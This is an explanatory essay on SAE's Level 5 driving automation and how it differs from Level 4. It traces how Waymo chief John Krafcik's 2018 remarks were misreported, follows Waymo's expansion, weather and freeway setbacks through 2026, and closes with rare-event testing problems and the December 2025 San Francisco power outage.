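# Level 5 driving and the idea of a fully autonomous AI agent

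## What does Level 5 mean, and how does it differ from Level 4?

Level 5, or full driving automation, is the highest level on a six-level scale that describes how much of the driving a vehicle's software does. Roughly, a Level 5 system drives wherever and whenever a competent human could. A Level 4 system also drives with nobody standing by to take over, but only in conditions its maker chose beforehand, such as the streets of one city. The companies that carry passengers without a driver run Level 4 systems. SAE International, an association of engineers in the car, truck and aerospace industries, first issued the scale as J3016 in January 2014, and its level numbers are now the usual shorthand for automated vehicles.

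Scales for AI agents (software built on an AI model that takes actions with tools to carry out a request) often have a top level called full autonomy too. Driving is the obvious precedent, so the exact wording of Level 5 matters beyond cars. That wording is odder and more modest than the name suggests.

### The six levels and their vocabulary

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which SAE wrote with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the current text. Its use is voluntary. It classifies features rather than whole vehicles, so one car can offer Level 1 cruise control on the motorway and a Level 4 valet feature that parks it. A feature's level depends on who does which part of the work and whether the feature works only under certain conditions.

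| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Operational design domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must be ready to take over | Limited |
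| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The second and third columns make up what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does in real time to get a vehicle through traffic: steering, accelerating and braking, noticing other road users and reacting to them, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. Following a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon, SAE divides driving into operational effort (split-second corrections of the wheel), tactical effort (whether to overtake, how fast to go) and strategic effort (whether to travel at all, when, and where to). The dynamic driving task covers the operational and tactical parts but not the strategic part, so no level automates the choice of destination.

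The operational design domain, or ODD, is the conditions in which a maker has designed a feature to work. These can include roads, area, weather, light, speed and time of day. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle designed to operate only on a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

Fallback is the response when the system cannot continue, either because something has broken or because the vehicle is about to leave its ODD. When the system performs the fallback, it brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash. The car might pull onto the shoulder, switch on its hazard lights and call for assistance, or in some circumstances stop in its lane.

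Level 3 and Level 4 differ in who handles the fallback. A Level 3 system may be able to pull over by itself most of the time, but it cannot guarantee this, so a person has to be ready to take over. In an interview with SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, gave the example of a failure on a bridge with no shoulder. A Level 4 system does guarantee the fallback, so anyone in the car is a passenger and can sleep.

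A Level 5 system does the same driving task and the same fallback as a Level 4 system. Their rows in the table differ in only one cell, which covers the limits on where and when the system works. An engineer turns a Level 4 system into a Level 5 system by removing those limits.

### What the text asks of a Level 5 system

SAE International defines Level 5, or full driving automation, as the sustained and unconditional performance of the whole driving task and its fallback. According to a note below the definition, "unconditional" means only that the system must be able to drive on-road anywhere in its region of the world, under all road conditions in which a typically skilled human driver could reasonably operate a conventional vehicle.

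"On-road" means publicly accessible roads, along with car parks and private campuses that let the public in, so Level 5 does not require off-road driving. The standard does not define "region of the world", though SAE's examples suggest an area about the size of a country. One example is a vehicle that can use all mapped roads in the United States that a human driver could navigate. The restriction to mapped roads seems to conflict with the same note's ban on design-based geographical restrictions.

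Level 5 is defined mainly by what a typically skilled human driver can do in an ordinary car, and such drivers sometimes give up. SAE lists white-out snow storms, flooded roads and glare ice as conditions in which a Level 5 system might also fail to finish a trip. It must then perform the fallback, for instance by pulling over and waiting for the weather to change. A Level 5 car that waits out a blizzard this way is working as designed. But the maker may not rule out conditions in which ordinary drivers carry on, such as night or steady rain. A Level 4 car can also stop for weather, and it may do so even when a typical human driver would continue.

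SAE never defines "typically skilled", and some cases are hard to judge. For example, locals may drive a steep, icy lane every winter morning while visitors refuse to try it. Such vagueness is common in law and engineering, and other cases are still clear. If most drivers in a region can handle snow and a system cannot, the system does not meet Level 5.

SAE considered the Level 5 requirement too strong if taken literally, even though it only asks a system to drive everywhere a typical human driver can. In a later section on practical considerations, SAE warns that this "might otherwise be impossible to achieve" and makes an exception for limits that don't reflect a weakness in the technology. For example, a system that can handle every road in the United States still counts as Level 5 if its maker prevents it from operating in Canada or Mexico because the law there forbids it or because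 those markets would be unprofitable.

This exception makes the level depend on the reason for a limit. Two cars could stop at the same border, one because its software has never learned the roads beyond and the other because its owner's lawyers advised against crossing, and only the second would be Level 5. SAE also acknowledges, in a footnote elsewhere, that makers may set the limits of any ODD for business reasons such as revenue and risk management. Under the exception, a taxi firm's system might qualify as Level 5 if its cars could drive anywhere in the country but served only one city because rural service was unprofitable. However, SAE's only worked example is a national border, and it separately objects to the phrase "fully automated" for low-speed vehicles designed for one city centre, so the published text doesn't settle the taxi firm's case.

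The manufacturer decides whether a system is Level 5. SAE International states that nobody can specify a complete set of tests to establish a feature's level, and that the level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A system designed as Level 5 does not automatically drop to Level 4 because it cannot handle one particular road. Likewise, a Level 4 system being tested with a safety driver at the wheel is still Level 4, and a Level 3 user who has dozed off is still responsible for the fallback.

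A level has to be stated in advance because it tells people what role they have, and that role must be settled before the trip starts. The web page *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language gloss on J3016, describes a stated level and ODD as a promise from the developer to the public. That promise can turn out to be false. In the SAE International interview, Wendling said that a firm would face serious liability if it sold a feature as Level 3 and then had it nag drivers after two seconds of inattention, and that competitors would probably call it out. Every driver of such a car would notice the nagging within minutes, but a false promise about every road in a region is much harder to detect, and SAE doesn't specify how many impassable roads would invalidate a claim to Level 5.

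This wording is still current, and the distinction between Level 4 and Level 5 dates from the standard's first edition in 2014. SAE International's *J3016* (2016) kept that edition's level names, numbers and functional distinctions. In March 2026 a standards reseller still listed SAE International's April 2021 text as the latest edition. ISO and SAE began a joint revision on 8 August 2023, according to the German standards body's project entry, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. In September 2026 the British standards body listed the 2021 counterpart of J3016, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review.

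### A step of a different kind

In its section on the ODD, SAE International acknowledges that a system's role and the conditions in which it plays that role are independent. One could draw them as two axes, but SAE combined them into a single list of levels for simplicity.

From Level 0 to Level 4, each step moves some of the work of driving from the person to the machine. At Level 4 the machine already does all the driving wherever the system operates, so the step to Level 5 measures how much of the world the system covers. Any system with less than full coverage stays at Level 4, however much its coverage grows. Level 4 therefore includes both the driverless shuttles that have run on enclosed airport tracks for decades and a car that could drive every road in a large country except for one mountain district its designers had ruled out. SAE does not allow fractional levels, such as 4.9,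 to mark the difference.

The numbers are therefore a poor guide to difficulty. SAE points out that a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is technically harder to build than the Level 4 airport shuttle. It describes the levels as nominal rather than ordinal. They name arrangements and do not rank systems by merit, sophistication or order of deployment, though few people read a list numbered from 0 to 5 that way.

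A scale of driving automation can work without a level for full automation. Before J3016, the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had published its own scale with five levels. According to SAE International, its task force largely adopted the German levels but made several adjustments, including adding a sixth level, full driving automation, which BASt had not described. The international association of car manufacturers, OICA, later adopted the BASt levels and also added a sixth to align with SAE. That SAE kept most of the German scale suggests five levels were already enough to classify the systems engineers were working on at the time.

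SAE lists the addition without giving a reason. The closest thing to a reason is a passage that calls Level 5 the inverse of Level 0. Someone who can drive can take an ordinary car anywhere ordinary cars go, but only a Level 5 vehicle would meet all the same needs for someone who can't. *Driving Automation Definitions* states that a Level 4 vehicle without a steering wheel will not be able to reach every destination. If it can't reach a blind passenger's workplace, covering many other streets does little to make up for that.

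I would not want to lose that point in the objections that follow, but it is a point about passengers.

It explains why someone would want a Level 5 car, but not whether engineers need Level 5 to classify what they have built.

### Formal and popular Level 5

Most people have encountered Level 5 through SAE International's one-page public chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). It says that a Level 5 feature "can drive the vehicle under all conditions", and its row of examples adds "everywhere". The chart omits the full definition's references to a region of the world and a typically skilled driver, as well as its exception for floods and ice. In the SAE International interview, Wendling defended the chart as a simplified version, for laypersons, of an engineering document that was never really aimed at them, and said that SAE had received few complaints about it.

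The standard defines Level 5 as driving with no designed limit on conditions, measured against what a typically skilled driver can manage in the same region. The popular version simplifies this to a car that drives anywhere, at any time, in any weather. That changes the claim, because no car will ever meet the popular version if "any weather" includes a road under two metres of water. Someone who declares Level 5 impossible may be right about the popular version without having shown anything about the formal one.

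Another common definition of Level 5 leaves out coverage. *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a guide from the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes Level 5 as the complete absence of intervention by a driver. But the absence of a driver isn't enough to distinguish Level 5 from Level 4, since the same guide places Waymo's driverless taxis at Level 4 and reports that no system had reached Level 5 by early 2026.

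### Full in what respect?

The newspaper's mistake is easy to make because "full" can refer to at least three things. Scope is the range of tasks and conditions a system can handle. Independence is how far it works without human help, approval or supervision. Goal-setting concerns who decides what the system should achieve. Level 5 is full in scope, measured against what a human driver can handle, but it doesn't guarantee full independence and doesn't cover goal-setting.

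SAE International allows remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle that has met a situation it cannot manage. In one of SAE's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and an assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. This does not lower the level, because the system still does all the driving. Wendling distinguished remote driving from remote assistance using the example of a double-parked car that blocks the lane. The vehicle is Level 3 if a person in the operations centre steers it around the car with a joystick, and Level 4 if the person sends instructions that the vehicle carries out itself.

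Level 5 vehicles still need remote assistants. In August 2026 the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme affiliated with SAE, issued guidance on training remote assistants that describes their work as support for both Level 4 and Level 5 vehicles (AVSC, 2026). A fleet of fully automated cars may have a staffed control room, as well as people who dispatch, clean and repair the cars.

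People set the goals at every level of driving automation. SAE International declines to use the word "autonomous" for driving systems, partly because autonomy in law means self-government, and even the most advanced driving systems follow their users' commands. The user of a Level 5 car enters a destination and the car drives there. In a taxi or delivery fleet, software may also choose the routes, the timing and even the next destination, but for purposes the dispatcher has set.

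Scope, independence from human help, and the ability to choose goals can vary separately. An airport shuttle on a closed track has very little scope but can run with hardly any help. A Level 5 car that contacts a remote assistant about a plastic bag in the road has far more scope but somewhat less independence. A car that chose its own destination would have an ability that no J3016 level describes, even if its driving were mediocre.

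### Five complaints about a top level

Critics of Level 5, or of the top level on any similar scale, may object that it is incoherent, untestable, unachievable, uneconomic or unwise. Evidence for one of these objections often doesn't support the others, and each needs a different answer.

A level is incoherent if its description contradicts itself, so that no system could fit it. The marketing term "Level 2-Plus" is an example. Wendling told SAE International that no such level exists, because one cannot claim that a car performs the complete driving task and then add that the driver must keep watching because the car sometimes gets things wrong. Watching the road is part of the task, so only a change of wording could fix the claim, not a better sensor. Formal Level 5 has no such contradiction. Popular Level 5 has a different defect, which more engineering also cannot fix, because it requires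 something physically impossible.

A level can be meaningful even if no practicable set of trials could show that a system has reached it. SAE acknowledges that no complete test can verify any of its levels, but the problem is probably worst at Level 5. A Level 4 feature has a stated operational design domain (ODD), so testers can sample from a bounded set of roads and conditions. For Level 5, they would have to sample from every situation that a typical driver in the region could manage, including ones nobody has thought to write down.

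Calling a level out of reach means that nobody can build such a system, at least with current methods. In 2021 Wendling described the privately owned Level 5 car as "still a hypothetical vehicle". Such a car could collect relatives from the airport on its own, and its owner could also drive it by hand. John Krafcik, then the head of Waymo, had gone further in 2018, saying that cars would never drive in all conditions. Objections like these can become outdated, because an engineer could refute them by building the system, but that would not answer the objection that a level is incoherent.

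A working system can also be unprofitable. BMW and Mercedes-Benz both brought Level 3 features to market, and S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that both are backing away from them. The equipment cost buyers €6,000 to €7,000, and until recently it worked only in good weather, on approved German motorways, at up to 60 kilometres per hour. The manufacturer is also liable while a Level 3 feature is driving. BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable, and BMW is dropping the feature from the revised 7 Series. Because the product was narrow and expensive, this is little evidence of what people would pay for a car that could take them anywhere, but it does show that a working system can lose to a cheaper one that does less.

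The last complaint is that a level is unwise. Someone can accept that the system makes sense, works and sells, and still think people ought not to hand over that much control. SAE International expects a Level 5 system to bring the car to a safe stop when a user asks, and mentions an emergency lever as one way to ask in a vehicle without pedals. A manufacturer could build a car that ignored the lever. It might drive just as well and make fewer needless stops, but the objection would be to the passengers' loss of control rather than to its driving.

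## Why did industry leaders say Level 5 might never come, and were they right?

John Krafcik ran Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, from 2015 to 2021. In November 2018, a few weeks before Waymo was due to start charging for rides, he twice cast doubt on the idea of a car that can drive anywhere. Within two months, several motoring sites reported him as saying that such cars, or even autonomous cars in general, would never exist. His actual claims were narrower, and some are compatible with the formal definition of Level 5.

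### What Krafcik said

At a Wall Street Journal conference on 13 November 2018, Krafcik said that driverless vehicles would not be ubiquitous for decades and would need driver assistance for many years, according to Bloomberg News' *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades* (2018). He did not expect the technology ever to work in all weather and without some "user interaction", and he called the problem "really, really hard". Waymo had taken seven years to put its first driverless cars on the road, a couple more to revise the design and send out a small fleet, and another year to get 100 cars driving themselves.

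The technology site CNET covered the same talk under a headline saying that autonomous cars "won't ever be able to drive in all conditions". The Auto Channel's *The Beginning Of The End Of Autonomous Riding Puffery* (2018) reproduces part of CNET's report, in which Krafcik says that driverless cars are "truly here" and that "autonomy always will have some constraints". The statement that the industry will never reach the highest level is CNET's paraphrase.

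Eight days later CNN published an interview with Krafcik. The reporter, who had the popular version of Level 5 in mind, wrote that Krafcik thought it was impossible, but Krafcik's quoted words are milder. He called Level 5 "a somewhat unreasonable expectation" and "sort of not even necessary", because people so rarely drive from San Francisco to Santiago, Chile. The reporter also wrote that Krafcik doubted any company could replace human drivers in every conceivable scenario, "at least, not in the foreseeable future".

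CNET reported Krafcik's view of Level 5 as "never", Bloomberg reported that he couldn't envision it, and CNN reported it as both "impossible" and "not in the foreseeable future". None of their direct quotations contain "never", "impossible" or "Level 5". Krafcik did say "always", which is nearly as strong, but only about there being "some constraints". Formal Level 5 has constraints too, such as white-out snow, so his remark at the conference, taken literally, doesn't rule it out.

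### How "some constraints" became "will never exist"

On 7 January 2019 MacDailyNews (2019) quoted an article by Paris Marx on the blogging site Medium, which said that even Krafcik "now admits" that a Level 5 car "will never exist". Marx also changed the quotation slightly, to "autonomy will always have constraints". The altered version appears in other outlets, which suggests that they took it from Marx or each other rather than from the talk.

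*Autonomous cars will never exist says Waymo boss*, in the British magazine Auto Express, opens by restricting the claim to cars that can drive in any conditions, on any road, without human input. The headline omits that restriction, so it attributes to Krafcik the view that autonomous cars will never exist, two months after he had called them "truly here". The Australian site WhichCar put "will never exist" in quotation marks and wrote that Waymo had announced it. Andrew Chesterton, in *True autonomous cars will never work*, kept CNET's wording of the quotation and was more careful in the text, writing that Level 5 cars "might never actually happen".

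Marx and Auto Express also gave a reason: the sensors on self-driving cars work badly in rain and snow. Auto Express wrote that Krafcik could not imagine anyone solving this problem. Bloomberg reported that he doubted the technology would ever work in all weather, but did not mention sensors.

"Now admits" was misleading too, because Krafcik was describing the limits of a product that Waymo had already decided to build. Korosec (2017) had reported almost two years earlier, in *5 Things to Know About the Future of Google's Self-Driving Car Company*, that Waymo was aiming at Level 4.

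### Which complaints do his reasons support?

The Santiago example is mostly an argument that Level 5 is uneconomic, because few people will pay for a car that can make a trip hardly anyone wants to make. It is a weak argument about formal Level 5, since SAE only requires coverage of one region of the world. A human driver couldn't complete the journey by road either, because no road crosses the Darién Gap, a stretch of jungle between Panama and Colombia. A winter drive from Denver to a ski resort would have been a harder case for Krafcik, since people make that trip all the time in ordinary cars.

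His remark about weather is a complaint that Level 5 is out of reach, but whether it applies to the formal definition depends on which weather he meant. If he meant only weather that stops ordinary drivers, he was rejecting the popular version of Level 5. If he also meant ordinary rain, or snow in which people still drive to work, he was predicting that formal Level 5 would never arrive. It is unclear from the reports which he meant, although CNET's phrase about driving "at any time of year in any weather" sounds more like the popular version.

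"User interaction" is about independence rather than scope. A Level 5 car can still need a passenger to choose the destination or a remote assistant to give advice. Needing someone in the car to take over would be a serious obstacle to Level 5, but it would also rule out Level 4, and Krafcik was about to sell rides in a Level 4 system.

Jalopnik's *Autonomous Cars Should Be Ready for Snow Just in Time* quotes him, via CNET, as saying "You don't know what you don't know". That comes close to the complaint that Level 5 is untestable, since developers find out what can go wrong by driving, which makes it hard to write a complete list of tests beforehand. He didn't call Level 5 incoherent or unwise. He told CNN that it would be a long time before anyone took his hands off the steering wheel, but that was because he enjoys driving.

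### Was anyone more optimistic?

Chris Urmson led Google's car project until about the time it became Waymo, and then ran his own self-driving start-up. According to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, Urmson put the timescale for self-driving cars at "30 to 50 years". That is pessimistic, but someone could believe it and still expect Level 5 eventually.

In 2023, The Wall Street Journal asked three experts whether cars would ever reach Level 5. Juergen Reers of the consulting firm Accenture answered that this would take human-level artificial intelligence. Brooks agrees that a machine with human-level intelligence ought to be able to drive, but he thinks a self-driving car can do without it. If Reers is right, predicting that Level 5 will never come amounts to predicting that nobody will build human-level AI, whereas on Brooks's view Level 5 could come first. The formal definition of Level 5 supports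 Brooks, since it only requires a system to match an ordinary person at driving, though some driving requires wider understanding, such as working out what a stranger waving at the roadside wants.

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, was much more confident. On 25 January 2021, in posts included in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO Krafcik Steps Down* (2021), he wrote that moving Tesla's neural networks to video from eight cameras would "enable superhuman self-driving", with no change to the hardware in cars already on the road. But superhuman driving would not by itself make a car Level 5, because the level depends on where and when the car can drive. A car that drove better than people in Austin would not qualify if it could not handle a Minnesota winter.

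Musk and Krafcik also disagreed about the route to Level 5. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Dismisses Tesla Self-Driving Plan* (2021) describes Musk's plan as improving Tesla's driver assistance until it no longer needs supervision. That approach starts with broad coverage and tries to remove the human driver, while Waymo started without a driver in a small area and tried to expand it. Krafcik called it "a misconception" that a company could keep improving driver assistance until one day it could "magically leap to a fully autonomous driving system". He also said Waymo's sensors were orders of magnitude better than those of other manufacturers. Both routes lead to Level 5 in principle, but Waymo's produces a driverless service long before reaching it.

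### Why sell Level 4?

Level 4 lets a company earn money before its cars can drive themselves everywhere. People who buy a car expect it to handle every trip they take, including a yearly drive to a cabin in the mountains, but a taxi passenger only needs a car that can make today's trip. If that trip is outside the service area, the company loses one fare and the passenger travels another way.

The cost of the equipment also favours taxis. In early 2017, Korosec reported that a top-of-the-range lidar, a sensor that maps its surroundings with laser light, cost more than $75,000. Waymo had cut the cost by over 90 percent by making its own, but a car needs several sensors, and many in the industry expected self-driving cars to be too expensive for private buyers at first. A taxi can spread the cost over far more driving. Fox News reports that a robotaxi works 15 hours or more a day, whereas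 a private car is parked 95 percent of the time, so the robotaxi is in use for about twelve times as many hours.

Boundaries also help engineers because they limit what the developer has to test, as Engadget's *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* explains. When the cars do well, the company can extend the boundary. Waymo calls this "land and expand" in a statement quoted by the Miami Herald (2026).

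San Diego shows how quickly a driverless service can now expand. On 8 July 2026 Waymo (2026) announced that it would soon start driving there with no specialist behind the wheel, at first carrying only its own employees. Members of the public who had signed up began to get access at the start of September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). The service then covered about 50 square miles. By 14 October anyone in the city could download the app and hail a car, according to Waymo, and about three weeks later the service area expanded north to La Jolla.

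By January 2020 Krafcik was presenting this kind of repetition as the whole plan. *The Driverless Car Moonshot Is Over* (Leaf and Dunn, 2020) describes a dinner at which he placed the "moonshot" in 2015, when a car with no driver controls carried a passenger through Austin, Texas. After that, he said, the work was to do the same thing over and over with very high confidence. He said the investment, which he put at billions of dollars, could be earned back through taxi rides, urban deliveries, long-distance trucking, and selling the technology to carmakers. Waymo then had about 1,500 active monthly users, all in Phoenix.

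Not everyone at the dinner was persuaded. Lashinsky (2020), who had interviewed Krafcik on stage, wrote in *Waymo is still an expensive science project in search of a business* that the technology was costly, that companies had tested it only in fair-weather cities, and that guests were wondering when Alphabet would want its money back. Waymo's later growth resolves some of these doubts, but figures for rides and square miles don't show whether it makes a profit.

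The same business case makes Level 5 less likely. A company that expands one city at a time will presumably start where it can earn the most per car. The last roads it would need for Level 5, such as mountain passes and farm tracks open to the public, may never earn back the cost of making the system safe on them. A taxi firm could therefore keep growing profitably for decades and have no commercial reason to reach Level 5. Krafcik would then be right about the outcome, for the reason he gave in the Santiago example, even if Level 5 turned out to be technically possible.

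### How far Waymo had got by late 2026

Waymo has grown quickly since then. In May 2026 it reported a service area of more than 1,400 square miles across 11 cities. On 27 October, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company would add almost 250 more over the following week, in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. That makes roughly 1,650 square miles, excluding the service areas in the four newest cities. By 3 November its cars were operating in 15 US cities, according to *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

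Waymo's weekly paid rides have grown tenfold in about two years, from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which summarises a TechCrunch report.

Still, the 1,650 square miles Waymo covers are only about 0.05 percent of the land area of the United States. That percentage understates Waymo's reach, since most Americans live and travel in and around cities. But Waymo covers only a small fraction of the roads a typical driver could use.

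Waymo's service area is also an imperfect guide to what its cars can do. For example, Waymo does not serve Los Angeles International Airport, but the reason isn't obviously technical. The company is still in talks with airport officials, who said in 2025 that they would bring in robotaxis once a long-delayed passenger train was finished. Waymo began serving the Las Vegas airport in October 2026, with that airport's agreement. SAE's exception for legal and commercial limits would probably cover the lack of service at the Los Angeles airport.

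Waymo's trouble on freeways is harder to excuse. Its first public freeway rides in the Bay Area began in November 2025 (KQED, *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*). Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several cars drove into construction zones, and began to return to them in July (Holt, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). On 17 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then withdrew from freeways in every market (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

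The ban counts against Level 5 only because it reflected a weakness in the technology. The department acted after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites, which ordinary drivers also have to deal with. Waymo also withdrew in other states, where the department had no power.

### Has the weather forecast held?

Waymo said in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) that its system could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, and that it was working on snow. The following month it began driving in Minneapolis to prepare a service there (Waymo, 2025). It had tested in heavier snow in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, California's Sierra Nevada and upstate New York.

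Denver was meant to give Waymo's cars more practice in snow, but Westword reported that their arrival coincided with the city's hottest, driest winter in nearly a century. A Waymo spokesperson replied that the whole fleet benefits from what each vehicle learns, including in Minneapolis snowstorms. The company opened its Denver service to the public in September 2026 anyway. In late November, it was still testing how its cars drive in snow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

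The cars drive in ordinary rain, so the January 2019 claim that their sensors couldn't cope with it no longer holds, but heavy rain still stops them. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November 2026, when streets flooded and some of its cars blocked traffic, and again on 23 November ahead of more storms.

Some of this may not count against Level 5, because SAE doesn't require a Level 5 system to drive on flooded roads, and San Francisco's mayor had asked residents to avoid unnecessary travel before the second storm. But Engadget describes a Waymo that stopped in a flooded crosswalk on the 18th while other cars drove around it, so at least some human drivers were still getting through. Waymo also closed the service across the Bay Area, including on streets that were merely wet. A cautious taxi firm may be right to do that, but a Level 5 system would have to be able to drive on those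 streets.

### Does anyone claim Level 5?

Tesla's driverless service has come to resemble Waymo's, but it is smaller. In May 2026 Electrek counted roughly 44 autonomous Teslas in Austin, where the company had taken nearly a year to expand its service area from 20 to about 245 square miles. It had opened in Dallas and Houston in April, with service areas of 35 square miles or less, and most Tesla rides still had a safety driver. By late October, according to Lambert, the Houston service area had grown to about 250 square miles.

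Krafcik's objection to Musk's plan has partly held up. Tesla now gives some rides with nobody at the wheel, using only cameras, which is more than Krafcik's remark about sensors would lead one to expect. But it had to confine those rides to a limited area first, rather than going directly from a driver-assistance system that works widely to a driverless one that works just as widely.

No operator appears to claim Level 5. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 in its safety research, as Engadget notes in its explanation of the levels, and the US road safety regulator states that no Level 5 vehicle is on sale to consumers. It is less clear whether anyone is still aiming for Level 5. Waymo wants to drive in all weather and in more countries. It plans to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028 and to start a service in Madrid at some point after that. Those plans would remove some of its system's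 limits, but a taxi company can pursue them without promising to cover every road in a region.

### Was Krafcik right?

He was right that the limits would last at least this long, and he accurately described how the technology would spread. CNN reports that Waymo's cars operate in designated areas that widen over time.

If Bloomberg's phrase "driver assistance" meant a person in the car, Krafcik was too cautious. When he announced his departure in April 2021, less than three years after the conference, he could say that Waymo's fully autonomous service was open to everyone in its part of metropolitan Phoenix, according to TechTalks' *Waymo's new leadership & the future of self-driving cars* (2021). If he meant help from people outside the car, he was right, since Waymo still employs remote assistants.

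We can't yet tell whether his "decades" was right. Half a million rides a week is a lot for a service that had 1,500 monthly users in 2020, but few Americans live where they can hail one, and the loss of the freeways shows that coverage can also shrink. Another few years of tenfold growth would make "decades" look much too long. I wouldn't count on that, because the earlier growth started from a small base and in places Waymo had picked as suitable.

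The hardest part to judge is "never", which Krafcik's listeners added. Eight years without a Level 5 car is weak evidence that nobody can build one, because the leading company has been building something else since at least 2017. Snow is a better test because Waymo is trying to make its cars handle it, and most of it falls outside SAE's exceptions, since ordinary people in Denver and Minneapolis drive in it every winter. If Waymo's cars can keep carrying passengers through normal winters in those cities, the most serious technical reason in Krafcik's forecast will no longer apply, and the case against Level 5 will depend more on whether anyone would pay to cover the remaining roads.

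## What stands between Level 4 and driving everywhere?

Waymo can anticipate snow and practise driving in it every winter. A car that drives everywhere would also face situations nobody who built it had seen or thought of. Its developers would have to show that it is safe on roads where nobody has tested it, and someone would have to pay for that work on roads few people use.

### Events nobody has seen yet

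Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, explained the problem with rare events in a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018). Suppose a car encounters a "surprise", a dangerous situation that its designers didn't think of, once every million miles. Its developers test it for a billion miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world. They encounter about 1,000 surprises and fix every fault they find. How much safer the car is afterwards depends on how many different surprises the world contains.

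If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, and each turns up once in 100 million miles, testers who drive a billion miles will see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. But if there are 100,000 kinds, and each turns up once in 100 billion miles, the testers will see only 1 percent of them. After those are fixed, the car will meet a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

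The world with 100,000 surprises has a heavy tail, meaning that each rare event is very unlikely, but there are so many of them that together they make up much of the risk. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing failures as they occur. The car would also need a way to detect surprises, so that it could stay safe even when it didn't know what it was looking at.

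On his NASA slide Koopman put a question mark after the words "Heavy Tail Distribution", and the argument does depend on what the world is actually like. Developers can get some idea from their own logs by using the Good–Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and his wartime colleague I. J. Good. If a log contains N events, and N₁ of them are of kinds that appear only once, then:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ N₁ / N

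Some events in the log are one-offs, meaning no other event of their kind appears there. Only a one-off would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest of the log, so the share of one-offs is a fair guide to how often the next event will be new.

In an invented example, a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 2,000 of them were of kinds it has seen only once. The estimate is that about 20 percent (2,000 divided by 10,000) of the unusual events it meets next will be of a new kind.

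The same calculation distinguishes Koopman's two worlds. In both, testers meet about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, so the failure rates look identical. In the world with 100 possible kinds of surprise, hardly any appear just once and the estimate is close to zero, while in the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are one-offs and the estimate is 99 percent. A company that publishes only its failure rate omits this estimate, which would show whether more testing will help.

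The estimate's worst limitation affects the events that matter most for safety. Ohannessian and Mossel prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that nobody can learn the probability of unseen events to within a given proportion of its true value without further assumptions. An estimate of 20 percent from 10,000 events is unlikely to be off by more than a couple of percentage points. But if the log contains no one-offs, the estimate is zero, and the true chance might be one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion, which is an enormous difference for fatal crashes.

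The result also depends on how engineers sort events into categories. An engineer who files every object on the road under "debris" will find fewer one-off events than one who separates sofas from mattresses. The estimate also assumes that future events come from the same mix as past ones, which stops being true when a fleet moves to a new city.

The sorting problem is serious in driving because ordinary things can combine into an unfamiliar situation. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes a person standing at a stop sign with one hand on the pole. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding up the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it around. A developer will have plenty of training data on people, poles and stop signs, but may have very little that distinguishes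 a person holding up a sign from a person touching a fixed one.

### A power cut, two floods and some road works

The best-known failures of 2025 and 2026 involved more ordinary situations. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights on major roads. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's own account, reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many requests came in at once that a backlog built up, and some cars held up traffic while they waited for an answer.

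*SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), so some must have stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that caused the outage.

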